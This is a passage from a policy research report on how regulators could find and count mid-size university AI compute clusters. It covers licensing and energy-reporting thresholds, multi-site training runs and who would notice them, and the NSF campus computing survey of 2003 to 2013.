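A licence application names the buyer, the final user, the quantity and the intended use. BIS can investigate the buyer before approving the sale, and American officials can visit afterwards to check that the goods are where they should be. No other record in this section combines an owner, a chip count and a purpose. Applications are confidential, so a foreign university's own government may have no access to them. They exist only for sales that went through the licensing system, so when a Chinese university buys restricted chips from a local reseller that obtained them without a licence, the university's tender may be the only official document.

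BIS once planned a much wider system. Its AI Diffusion rule, published in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world, but it made an exception for small orders. BIS measures a chip by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Outside the most restricted countries, one buyer could have received up to 26.9 million of these units a year without a licence:

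26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s

The exception would have covered almost the entire mid-size range, and a university could have used it again the following year. Without it, BIS would have had to process a licence for every eight-chip server a foreign laboratory ordered. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. The exception suggests that licensing is an impractical way to find mid-size clusters, because an office that reviews each sale has good reason to exempt small orders.

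BIS also doesn't track licensed chips after delivery, apart from occasional inspections. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. This could help BIS confirm that a foreign university still has the chips it bought. The bill would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, so it would give BIS no information about Marlowe or Texas A&M's VISION.

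### How many chips an energy threshold covers

Energy rules apply to buildings above a certain power capacity, whatever their computers are doing. To find out which clusters they reach, an analyst has to convert kilowatts into chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 2.03 to allow for the rest of the server equipment:

700 W × 2.03 ≈ 1.42 kW per H100

The EU requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year. At 1.42 kilowatts per H100, the threshold is equivalent to about 350 H100s, well inside the mid-size range. Marlowe, at roughly 350 kilowatts, would be too small on its own. But the threshold applies to the whole data centre, and universities often keep their AI chips in the same building as storage and ordinary servers, so a data centre with a hundred H100s and 400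 kilowatts of other equipment would have to report.

The EU's rule exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, but it has no exemption for research. Operators report the data centre's name, owner, location, installed power, electricity and water use, and measures of its server and storage capacity, but not how many AI chips it has. An official can still calculate an upper limit on the number of chips from the installed power. A 600-kilowatt data centre could power about 420 H100s, or more H100-equivalents if its chips are newer and more efficient, but it might contain no AI chips.

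Operators must publish some basic information about their own sites, except trade secrets. Reports on individual data centres in the EU's central database are confidential, but the Commission publishes totals by country and for the EU as a whole. Many operators failed to report in the first round, in 2024, so a missing entry may mean that the data centre is too small to have to report or that its operator ignored the rule.

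Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act went further. It set the threshold at 300 kilowatts of connected power, enough for about 210 H100s, or somewhat fewer because the connection also supplies the cooling. Tübingen's Ferranti cluster would draw about 170 kilowatts, so on its own it would fall below the threshold. The Act also created a national register, part of which is public. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to bring the Act back into line with EU requirements, which could mean raising the threshold to 500 kilowatts.

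Germany's rules are the most useful existing ones for a regulator who wants a list of places where mid-size clusters might be. They have no research exemption, cover public and private owners, and identify buildings whose operators officials could then ask about AI chips. They would still miss a few servers in a laboratory's own machine room, unless the operator counted that room as part of a larger data centre.

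### American energy surveys

The United States is considering something similar for statistical purposes. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy-statistics office, proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or about 700 H100s. VISION has 760 H200s, which each draw as much power as an H100, so it would be just above the threshold by itself. Marlowe would be far below the threshold, although the data centre that houses Marlowe may not be.

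Facilities qualify by design capacity, so a half-empty machine room designed for 1 megawatt would count. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren about earlier trials, EIA (2026) defined a data centre as a dedicated building, or a separate part of one, that mainly houses computer servers and associated equipment. A machine room inside an engineering department could meet that definition. Campus facilities with several buildings that share power and cooling would also count, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on coverage by the legal news site JD Supra.

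EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend 12,200 hours in total, or just under nine hours each. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year for its proposed AI rule, which would be at least 330 hours per company if no more than 15 had to report. The requests differ greatly, since BIS would have asked about security and safety tests as well as hardware, while EIA wants energy use and the physical and operating features of each site. The comparison suggests that a short questionnaire about equipment need not be a heavy burden on a university.

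In March, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot surveys covering Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data centre, including its electricity consumption, cooling and servers. The pilots were designed to test questions EIA might ask, not to count all data centres, and EIA described the participants as companies, so university machine rooms were probably not a priority. EIA planned a second group of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September. Voltgrid News had found no published results from the pilots by late November.

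EIA said in its letter that it eventually aims to run a mandatory national survey, but the November notice does not state whether answering Form EIA-872 would be compulsory. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs approval. EIA hopes to run the survey later that year.

Even a complete response would be of limited use to an AI regulator. EIA would publish only totals, under a 2018 law that protects confidential statistics. That law also prevents an agency from passing identifiable answers to another office for enforcement unless the respondent agrees. A BIS official could learn how much electricity American data centres use, but not which university had reported a new 1-megawatt room. This protection may make universities more willing to answer honestly.

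Other American measures apply to much larger sites. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill, H.R. 9183, that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts (about 35,000 H100s) to report their environmental impact every year. The Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. According to 商傳媒, the federal electricity regulator has also approved a 50-megawatt threshold for a register of large power users. The same report says Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that would add computing sites to Form 861, which electricity companies already complete for EIA. If the form's threshold turns out to be low, EIA could learn about a university's cluster from its electricity supplier without asking the university.

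The best recent evidence on response rates comes from Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres in 2026 and paused some large grid connections until it was complete. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, sent questions to 461 projects that had each requested at least 25 megawatts, enough to power about 17,600 H100s. The questions covered ownership, power, water and public subsidies.

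About 95% of the projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, but later asked the developers for permission to publish some of them. By 3 December, only six projects had indicated they would agree. ERCOT thought developers might worry about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates.

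The paused connections may explain much of the high response rate, because developers waiting for electricity had a strong reason to cooperate. A university with a working cluster would not have the same incentive. But many universities already publish their chip counts and locations, so they might object less to a public list than commercial developers do.

### Official inventories

A government can find its own computers without a reporting law. Under a 2014 law, US federal agencies had to submit inventories of their data centres so that the White House could press them to close or merge sites. The inventories covered buildings, costs and efficiency. Agencies also publish annual lists of how they use AI, but these don't show which machine runs each program or how many chips that machine has.

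President Trump's November 2025 executive order launching the Genesis Mission came closer to a hardware inventory. The mission aims to speed up scientific research using AI and the national laboratories' data and computers. The order gave the Department of Energy 90 days to identify the federal computing, storage and network resources available for this, including its own supercomputers, cloud services and resources from industry partners. Such a list would help officials find spare capacity at places like Oak Ridge and Argonne, but the order did not require the department to publish it or universities to report machines they own.

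The National Science Foundation paid for many of the clusters in the ACCESS catalogue, but equipment bought with a federal grant normally belongs to the university that received the grant. A list of federally owned computers would therefore leave out DeltaAI in Illinois and Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh. Marlowe belongs to Stanford but is located at SLAC, a federal laboratory, so a federal inventory could include it if officials listed computers by location rather than by ownership.

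California might produce its own partial inventory. SB 53 provides for a group of experts to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Their report, due by 1 January 2027, must describe the state's existing public, private and non-profit "cloud computing platform infrastructure". This part of the law applies only if the legislature funds it. The inventory could also leave out many university machines, since a campus cluster that runs jobs through a scheduler is not necessarily a cloud platform.

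### Which clusters each rule covers

The table applies the main rules to clusters of four sizes. For the energy rules, it assumes that the building contains only the H100s and their servers. Under the model rules, a cluster's size alone creates no duty, so the table gives how long the whole cluster would take to reach the threshold at 40% utilisation.

| Rule and status in late 2026 | 100 H100s | 500 H100s | 2,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
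|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reports, 10²⁰ operations per second (revoked) | no | no | no | borderline |
| EU marker for general-purpose models, 10²³ FLOP (in force) | 29 days | 6 days | 1.5 days | 42 minutes |
| EU systemic-risk models, 10²⁵ FLOP (in force) | 8 years | 19 months | 5 months | 3 days |
| California, 10²⁶ operations (in force), and New York (from January 2027) | 80 years | 16 years | 4 years | 29 days |
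| US small-order exception, up to about 1,700 H100s a year (withdrawn) | no licence | no licence | licence | licence |
| German data-centre register, 300 kW under the 2023 Act | no | yes | yes | yes |
| EU data-centre reports, 500 kW (in force) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| US energy survey, 1 MW (proposed) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Texas audit, 25 MW (2026 only) | no | no | no | yes |
| US environmental reports, 50 MW (bill) | no | no | no | yes |

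## Could several research clusters together run a large training job, and who would notice?

A mid-size cluster alone would need months or years to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and longer to reach California's 10²⁶. Several clusters training one model together could reach these thresholds sooner. The number of clusters needed depends on how much computing they lose to slow links, mismatched chips, failures and queues. Researchers measured several of these losses in 2025 and 2026.

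### How many clusters it would take

The earlier example of 256 H100s, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, yields about 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If distance cost nothing, the number of such clusters would be:

10²⁵ ÷ (7.9 × 10²³) ≈ 13

10²⁶ ÷ (7.9 × 10²³) ≈ 127

Thirteen clusters would have about 3,300 H100s between them, and 127 would have about 32,500. The 20 mid-size research machines with published sizes have about 11,000 H100-equivalents in total. Together they could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days without losses, which is more than three times the European threshold but about a third of California's.

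Distance does slow training. In ordinary training, the chips update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

Newer methods avoid most of this traffic by letting each site train alone for a while. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, used one of them to train a small language model on three public supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. Each site starts a round with the same model and takes 100 or more training steps on its own share of the text. It then sends a central server the change in its weights, the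 numbers that training adjusts. The server combines the changes:

new model = old model + 0.7 × (p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + p₃Δ₃)

Here Δ is one site's change to the model, and p is that site's share of the text processed in the round. The server also adds part of the previous round's update to the model, then sends the new model to every site.

In tests on LUMI, exchanging weights and saving the model took about 110 seconds per round, however long the round was. That was 32% of the total time with 100 steps per round, but 3.1% with 2,000. Larger models have more weights to exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections and compressed each participant's changes to the model more than 146-fold. Participants computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged changes for 70 seconds, so their chips were computing about 94.5%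 of the time.

Mixing chip types also wastes computing time, because the server has to wait for the slowest site. When Palanciyan and colleagues gave equal work to LUMI's AMD chips and Snellius's faster H100s, Snellius finished early and sat idle for 75% of the training phase. Giving Snellius more work per round cut the idle time to 8%.

Restarts and failures may slow training more than distance between clusters does. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) found in *Apertus 1.5* that starting jobs, saving and loading the model, and stalls before failures reduced the effective speed of their largest training run by about 30%, even though it used a single site. The table adds these losses one at a time.

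| Losses included | Clusters for 10²⁵ FLOP | Clusters for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 127 |
| Slow links (5.5%) | 14 | 135 |
| Slow links and mixed chips (a further 8%) | 15 | 147 |
| Slow links, mixed chips, restarts and outages (a further 30%) | 21 | 209 |
| All of these, with each cluster available half the time | 42 | 418 |

The 30% may partly double-count interruptions that the 40% utilisation figure already allows for. Still, the first three losses together leave about 61% of the computing, which is close to an independent result. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, and achieved 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a single data centre.

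The last row is an assumption because queue delays vary too much to give a single figure. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that waiting times at US national laboratories were unpredictable and could take up most of a run's duration. In an idealised projection by Palanciyan and colleagues, a 40-hour queue at Snellius increased the time for a job shared with LUMI from 1.1 days to 2.3.

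Splitting training across sites also makes each FLOP less useful. The three-site model reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for a model trained at one site on the same amount of text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need 1.5 times as much compute as one site to produce an equally good model, and extrapolates to six times for 10,000 sites. On the same curve, 21 clusters would need about 1.8 times as much. Because a legal threshold counts every FLOP, the 21 clusters could cross the European threshold with a model that one site could have trained with about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Matching a model trained at one site with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 44 clusters.

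The smallest mid-size clusters would have trouble taking part, because this method requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model. Xu and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.2 terabytes of memory, including the values that the training algorithm stores. By a common rule of thumb, 10²⁵ FLOP suits a model of about 290 billion parameters, which would need about 5 terabytes, slightly more than the 4.8 terabytes that 60 H100s have.

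### Large models on public research machines

The best-documented large academic training run used one very large machine. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) led the training of Apertus, a family of open language models, on the centre's Alps machine. According to *Apertus* (2025), training the 70-billion-parameter model took an estimated 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two thirds of the European threshold. The run used between 2,048 and 4,096 GH200 chips over several months, for a total of about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime. The developers estimate that the same training would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips if everything were already set up.

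Those 6 million GPU-hours imply a utilisation of about 32%. If university clusters did no better, 17 of them would have to work together to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, before counting any efficiency lost because the clusters are far apart.

For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues continued training the 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips and the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024. The main stages took 1.5 million GPU-hours for the larger model and 225,000 for the smaller one. A cluster of 256 similar chips could supply 225,000 GPU-hours in 37 days, so a mid-size machine could have handled the work on the smaller model. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). By that estimate, training the larger model has taken about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP across both versions, still below the European threshold.

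Individual mid-size clusters have trained much smaller models. The largest example described here is Stanford's PSI-32B, at about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has a cluster called TX-GAIN with 632 chips of an H100 variant. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes how the laboratory used 256 of them to train a model of binary code, the form of software that computers execute. The example above used the same number of chips, but this model has only 350 million parameters. Its training would have reached 10²³ FLOP only after about 48 trillion tokens, three times as many as the first Apertus was trained on.

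### Training runs spread across sites

The published runs that trained a model from scratch across several sites were smaller than the Apertus run. The table gives estimates of their training compute based on parameter and token counts.

| Run | Participants | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | about 17 per round | about 135 B200 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-1 | up to 14 | up to 112 H100 | 6 × 10²² |
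| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines over 40 days | mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Snellius, LUMI and Frontier | 3 | 4 H100 and 8 AMD MI250X | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind by both compute and model size. The claim about compute is less certain, since Epoch AI estimated that earlier runs used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Either way, training runs over the internet have so far been about as large as one university cluster could manage alone, since 256 H100s could do as much in 90 days. The chip count in the table assumes that each participant had eight B200s, the minimum, and 135 B200s are equivalent to about 300 H100s.

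The test on three supercomputers used only one server at each site, and together those servers had less capacity than one server with eight H100s. The test therefore shows that the method works across public research centres, but not how well it would work at scale.

US national laboratories have used more chips, though with existing models. Kotevska and colleagues describe an experiment in which the laboratories simultaneously reserved 64 servers on each of four machines, Aurora, Polaris, Frontier and Perlmutter. The servers had more than 1,700 GPUs in total, from three manufacturers, and the laboratories used them to adapt a 7-billion-parameter model to chemistry. The shared model performed better than any model trained on a single site's data. Only Polaris, with about 700 H100-equivalents, is mid-size.

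A second project linked Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos, the three US nuclear-weapons laboratories. The labs began by further training models of up to 70 billion parameters on published scientific papers. They later moved the system to classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained on proprietary data held at the three sites. None of the projects that Kotevska and colleagues reviewed included an NSF computing centre.

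No run in these sources combined several mid-size university clusters to train a large model. The 13-cluster example is therefore still a calculation, though each of its parts has worked at a smaller scale.

### Academic pools

Universities already share chips across many sites, but mostly for small jobs. In spring 2025, the National Research Platform (NRP) had more than 1,400 GPUs at over 70 sites, mainly in the United States (Weitzel, Graves and colleagues, 2025, *The National Research Platform*). Users see it as a single cluster. It has about 420 servers, and its GPUs range from old gaming cards to recent data-centre chips.

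If these GPUs are on average between a tenth and half as fast as an H100, the whole pool is equivalent to 140 to 700 H100s, about the size of one mid-size cluster. Even at the upper figure, running every chip on one job for 90 days at 40% utilisation would yield about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The real total would be much lower, because most of the servers are far apart and have only a few GPUs each.

In one 12-month period, 412 research groups used 6.6 million GPU-hours on the National Research Platform (NRP), a little over half of what 1,400 GPUs could supply in a year. Average GPU utilisation was 21%, and rose to 31% after the operators introduced reservations for A100s, so many groups probably held GPUs that were mostly idle.

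The pool's operators run software on each server that keeps a central inventory up to date. This makes the hardware easier to count, because a single organisation can list chips at 70 sites.

### Who would notice

Other users might notice a large run first. Running 256 chips for 90 days uses about 553,000 GPU-hours, as much as Marlowe supplies to all its users in four months. A team there would have to arrange "hero" runs, and every other group would have to wait.

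The staff of a computing centre would also know about a large training job. CSCS allocated 9 million GPU-hours to the Apertus 1.5 project and set aside a block of servers that grew from about 150 to 600. For the first Apertus, it created a special queue for large jobs and extended their time limit to 48 hours. Its engineers worked on the network, storage and operating system, and wrote about this work with colleagues from universities and suppliers in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). A smaller run on a well-maintained university cluster might need much less help, so the cluster's administrators could know less about it.

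The table shows what different people can learn about such a job.

| Who | What they see | What they can tell about its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who read scheduler logs | project account, number of chips, times | which project it belongs to, but not what the program is for |
| Allocation committee | application and requested hours | the stated aim, before the run starts |
| System administrators | programs, storage, errors | often that it is AI training, and more if they help the team |
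| Network operators | senders, receivers, times and volumes of data | very little without asking |
| Funders | proposal, progress reports, papers | the stated aim and results, often months later |

A long run can be hard to recognise in scheduler logs because it consists of many jobs. The project's records list the main training of the larger Apertus 1.5 model as 130 segments totalling 867 hours.

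Administrators can sometimes see which program a job is running. When people were secretly mining cryptocurrency on the NRP's machines, its first alarms went off whenever servers were overloaded, but legitimate research often triggered them. The operators now use Falco, a security program that records the commands each job runs and the software package it comes from. Administrators can use these records to identify a known training program, but not to tell whether the model is for medicine or surveillance.

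At CSCS, the security staff noticed the Apertus 1.5 project while it was still collecting data. The team was downloading images from a huge number of websites, a few of whose addresses were on security blacklists. The requests set off the centre's monitoring, and internet providers eventually blocked an address that the project shared with other Alps users. The team paused the downloads until it had built a better filter with the network and security staff. The alarm had nothing to do with the model's size or possible uses.

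Funders and allocation programmes leave the clearest public record. For example, *FedQueue* (2026), a study of training across US laboratories, acknowledges an award of computer time from a Department of Energy programme and names the facilities that supplied it. Such acknowledgements usually appear only after the work is finished.

If a run were split evenly across 13 clusters, each centre's logs would cover only a thirteenth of it. The project's leaders would know the total, and so would a funder or allocation programme that supported every site. None of the people in the table normally reports to an AI regulator. Under the European and American rules on AI models, any duty to report falls on the developer, so the regulator depends on the research team to add up its own compute.

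### Are research clusters a minor concern?

One position is that regulators can largely ignore these clusters because they are small, oversubscribed and run in the open. The size argument is strong for the largest models. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 209 whole clusters after losses, ten times the number of mid-size machines with published sizes. Epoch AI put the largest company data centres at about 300,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025. One of those could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day at 40% utilisation, while 21 universities would have to give up their clusters for three months to do the same.

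Together, the 20 machines could pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP even after losses, so their size is a weaker reason to rule out a joint run at that level. The obstacle is the time and cooperation it would take.

The claim that research clusters are oversubscribed is only partly true. Jobs have used about three quarters of Marlowe's available time, which leaves little room for a three-month run. The NRP's low utilisation suggests that older and scattered chips are idle more of the time, but they are also the hardest to use for training a large model.

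Universities are often open about their training runs because their researchers want to publish. The Apertus team released its weights, code and data recipes, and Stanford announces its largest runs in advance. But the weapons laboratories now train across sites on classified machines, and company research groups have little reason to describe their work. Universities could also stop announcing runs, since they are not required to publish.

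### Do many small owners add up?

Regulators can find a few huge data centres much more easily than many small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says this makes concentrated computing an attractive point of control, and warns that new training methods could allow large runs on scattered hardware. Some researchers want to train models this way. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) proposes training new models on underused GPUs at many institutions, though it says their different chips, memory and software make this difficult.

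If 1,000 universities together have between 20,000 and 200,000 H100-equivalents beyond the known machines, as assumed earlier, they could perform between 3.7 × 10²⁵ and 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, after losses from links, mixed chips and restarts. The upper figure passes California's threshold, but it assumes that every university gives all its chips to the same project, and many universities would have too few chips to hold the model.

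Persuading institutions to cooperate may be harder than connecting their machines. Kotevska and colleagues find that joint training projects most often fail because people and procedures are poorly coordinated, and that contracts and legal approval are among the causes of delay. Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants over its lifetime, but it rewarded them for contributing and did not need a research contract with each one.

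This position gets stronger as the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Meta's older Llama-2-70B, with a little over half the training compute. The comparison is rough because the two models used different data and Llama did better on some other tests. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 21 clusters today would take six in two years and three in three years, without any university buying new chips.

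The same savings would help the large companies, so the gap to the leading models may not close. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading companies, but had started about 1,000 times smaller. It doubts that such projects can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A regulator concerned only with the most capable models can therefore wait, but one concerned with any model above a fixed level of ability has less time. A single mid-size cluster can already train a biological model above the lower threshold in the revoked US order.

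## What happened when governments and research bodies tried to count these machines?

Between 2003 and 2013, the National Science Foundation (NSF) regularly asked every large US research university about its computers, and almost all answered. NSF then dropped the questions because few people used the results and many of the biggest universities could not report most of their machines. The questionnaires and official notices from those years are the best available evidence of how a count of campus computing works in practice.

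### Adding computers to a survey of buildings

The count began as part of a survey of floor space. In 1985 Congress, concerned about the state of university laboratories, told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to survey research facilities every two years. NSF surveyed a sample of institutions in 1986 and later switched to a census, because federal and state agencies and the universities found complete data more useful (NSF, *Survey of Science and Engineering Research Facilities*).

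In 2003 the National Science Foundation (NSF) added a second questionnaire to its survey, called Part 2, on computing and networks. It sent that year's survey to colleges and universities that spent at least $1 million a year on research and development, to historically black colleges with any research spending, and to non-profit biomedical institutions. NSF already ran a separate survey of university research spending, so it had a reliable list of institutions to ask. The list did not include companies' research groups.

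According to Campus Technology's 2003 article *Get Ready to Quantify Your Computing and Network Capacity*, NSF would write to each university's president, who would have two weeks to name a coordinator. The coordinator would pass the computing questions to the IT office and submit the office's answers through a website. The article warned IT managers that this would take staff time they had not budgeted for.

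Most institutions found the time to respond. Campus Technology's *The NSF May be Measuring Your Institution’s Computing Power* (2005) reports that 465 responded to the first round and that only a handful left out the network data. The 2003 article gave February 2004 as the hoped-for date for the data, but the National Science Foundation's first brief with network figures came out in July 2005, according to the publications list on its *Survey of Science and Engineering Research Facilities* page.

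The law required NSF to run the survey but did not require universities to answer it. NSF told them they could skip any question or the whole form. It also said it would publish most answers under each university's name, which it expected to encourage responses because universities could then compare themselves with their peers.

### Which machines counted

The National Science Foundation (NSF) changed its definition of a high-performance computer several times. Its 2005 definition was a system that "performs at the fastest rate currently available", with no minimum speed. Under that definition, 62% of 452 colleges and universities had at least one, according to NSF's *Most Colleges and Universities Obtain Bandwidth Through State and Regional Consortia* (2007). Many of these machines belonged to single schools or departments. At 44% of the universities that had such systems, none was generally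 available to all faculty.

The next form, the National Science Foundation's *FY 2007 Survey of Science and Engineering Research Facilities*, set a minimum peak speed of 1 teraflop/s (10¹² FLOP/s) for each system. It also counted only "centrally administered" systems, meaning those run by a separate unit with its own staff and budget and a mission to support researchers. In the instructions' example, a university with three clusters of half a teraflop/s each should report that it has no high-performance cluster.

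*Institutions Increase Networking Capacity, Gap Between Doctorate- and Nondoctorate-Granting Institutions Widens* (Christovich 2010) reported that only about 22% of universities had a machine that met the new definition. The change in definition is a much better explanation for the drop from the headline figure two years earlier than most universities having given up their supercomputers.

The 2007 form had 37 questions, many of them about hardware design. Universities sorted their clusters by number of servers and by cores per processor (one, two, four or eight), and reported the floor area of their machine rooms. These measures were reasonable for clusters of ordinary processors but would be misleading for AI hardware. Stanford's Marlowe, with 31 servers, would fall into the smallest size band, for clusters of up to 128 servers.

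GPUs first appeared by name in the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s *FY 2011 Survey of Science and Engineering Research Facilities*, as a type of system that universities could tick. NSF asked for the speed of clusters and two other designs, but not of GPU systems. In the final round, the *FY 2013 Survey of Science and Engineering Research Facilities*, universities reported how many of their systems contained accelerators such as GPUs. A cluster with two GPUs and a cluster with a thousand would each have counted as one system. NSF never collected the number or model of the chips, so nobody can convert its data into H100-equivalents.

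NSF also raised the minimum speed to 10 teraflop/s in 2013, removed twelve questions and added two on cloud services. The new minimum would not have stayed useful for long, because a single H100 is more than six times as fast in 64-bit arithmetic and any university with one in a central machine would now qualify.

The three forms also did not specify a number format. That hardly mattered in 2011, when supercomputer speeds normally referred to 64-bit arithmetic. Today, two universities could both follow the instructions and report very different speeds for the same chip.

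### What universities reported

The table shows the three rounds that used the 1 teraflop/s minimum. The figures come from NSF's brief on the 2011 survey, which R&D World republished. The median covers only universities that had a qualifying system.

| Survey year | Universities that answered | With a central system of at least 1 teraflop/s | Median total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 449 | 99 (22%) | 4 teraflop/s |
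| 2009 | 494 | 136 (28%) | 8 teraflop/s |
| 2011 | 539 | 192 (36%) | 14 teraflop/s |

In 2011 NSF surveyed 554 colleges and universities, and 97% of them answered. Twenty-four had central systems with a combined speed of at least 100 teraflop/s, and another 29 had between 40 and 100. Only four universities had reached 40 teraflop/s in 2007. Large central machines were mostly at universities that award doctorates, 47% of which had a qualifying system, compared with less than 9% of other institutions.

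Some of this growth came from the minimum speed staying fixed while processors improved every year. A university could pass 1 teraflop/s by replacing an old cluster with a new one at the same price. Reorganisation may also have contributed. Christovich notes that universities were increasingly centralising the ownership and management of their machines. This could bring machines that NSF had previously left out into the count, even though nobody had bought anything.

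Even so, the census found far more universities with supercomputers than the Top500 did. insideHPC's *NSF Report* (2013) counted 21 American academic systems on the June 2013 Top500, while 192 universities had reported a central machine two years earlier. The main reason is that the Top500's minimum speed was much higher. The slowest academic machine on that list, at Clemson University, reached 96.9 teraflop/s on the list's test, almost 100 times NSF's minimum.

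The two counts are closer for large machines. NSF counted 24 universities with at least 100 teraflop/s, and the Top500 listed 21 academic systems. The comparison is approximate because NSF added up the peak speeds of all of a university's central systems, while the Top500 measures each machine separately. The similar counts still suggest that universities with big central machines reported them fairly reliably.

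NSF also collected data on outside users, which the Top500 does not record. Of the universities with central systems in 2011, 72% shared them with other colleges or universities and 18% shared them with companies. An export-control office could have learned from this that a university's machine may have outside users, but not who they were or how much computing each one received, because universities reported only the type of user.

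### Machines in laboratories

NSF's survey had a 97% response rate, but it asked only about central systems, to make the form easier to complete. It therefore left out the many other machines that researchers ran with outside funding, which administrators found hard to track.

This affected the largest universities most. NSF analysed the 2011 data and found that 21 of the 100 universities with the highest research spending could not report any high-performance computing, because they did not run it centrally. Ten of those 21 were in the top 50. At least 15 more of the top 100 reported exceptionally low totals, because their central offices ran only a small part of what they had. The figures for more than a third of the top 100 were therefore missing or much too low.

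At least 192 universities therefore had a supercomputer of some kind, since that many had central systems. NSF could not estimate how many others did, because it had no data on laboratory machines. It concluded that the gaps in its data limited its ability to publish national totals and trends or to compare leading universities. The gaps also undermined the reason NSF had given universities to take part, since comparing themselves with their peers is of little use if a third of the strongest ones are missing.

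A repeat of the survey would now count some laboratory hardware. Condo clusters with central staff, such as Stanford's Sherlock, would probably qualify under the 2013 definition, but a rack of GPUs in a professor's own machine room still would not.

### Why NSF stopped asking

Universities were willing to take part. The 2013 survey as a whole had a 99% response rate, according to the *Description of Statistical Methodology* from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The centre is NSF's statistics office, which ran the survey and argued for ending Part 2.

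NSF's filing to the budget office describes a lack of interest in the survey's results. In 2013 NSF's own division for research computing reviewed the survey and found the information "not useful for program planning at NSF" and probably not very useful to universities. Between 2012 and 2014 the statistics office consulted specialists through a workshop, interviews and conferences. The consultations indicated that even people who knew about the data rarely used them, and web statistics showed little traffic to the data files. Many potential users thought the figures would be hard to use in their decisions.

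The figures were also old by the time they were published. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Comments on the Intent To Discontinue Part 2* (2014) says that collecting and publishing the data typically took 16 months from the end of the year they covered. The median university's central capacity rose by 75% between 2009 and 2011. At that pace, it would grow by about another 45% in those 16 months. NSF also had to keep revising its questions as the hardware changed, which made survey rounds harder to compare.

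That notice, published in June 2014, gave the public until mid-August to comment. NSF received one response, which supported the decision. In July, it emailed the presidents of all participating universities, and none objected. The White House science office also agreed. A year later, NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2015) announced that NSF would drop the questions because they had not produced "clear and useful metrics".

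The survey's current documentation, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Survey of Science and Engineering Research Facilities* (2024), gives a slightly different summary, stating that an "in-depth investigation" had found it "no longer feasible, appropriate, or cost-effective" to collect the data. This investigation was probably the combination of internal review, interviews and web statistics described in the budget filing.

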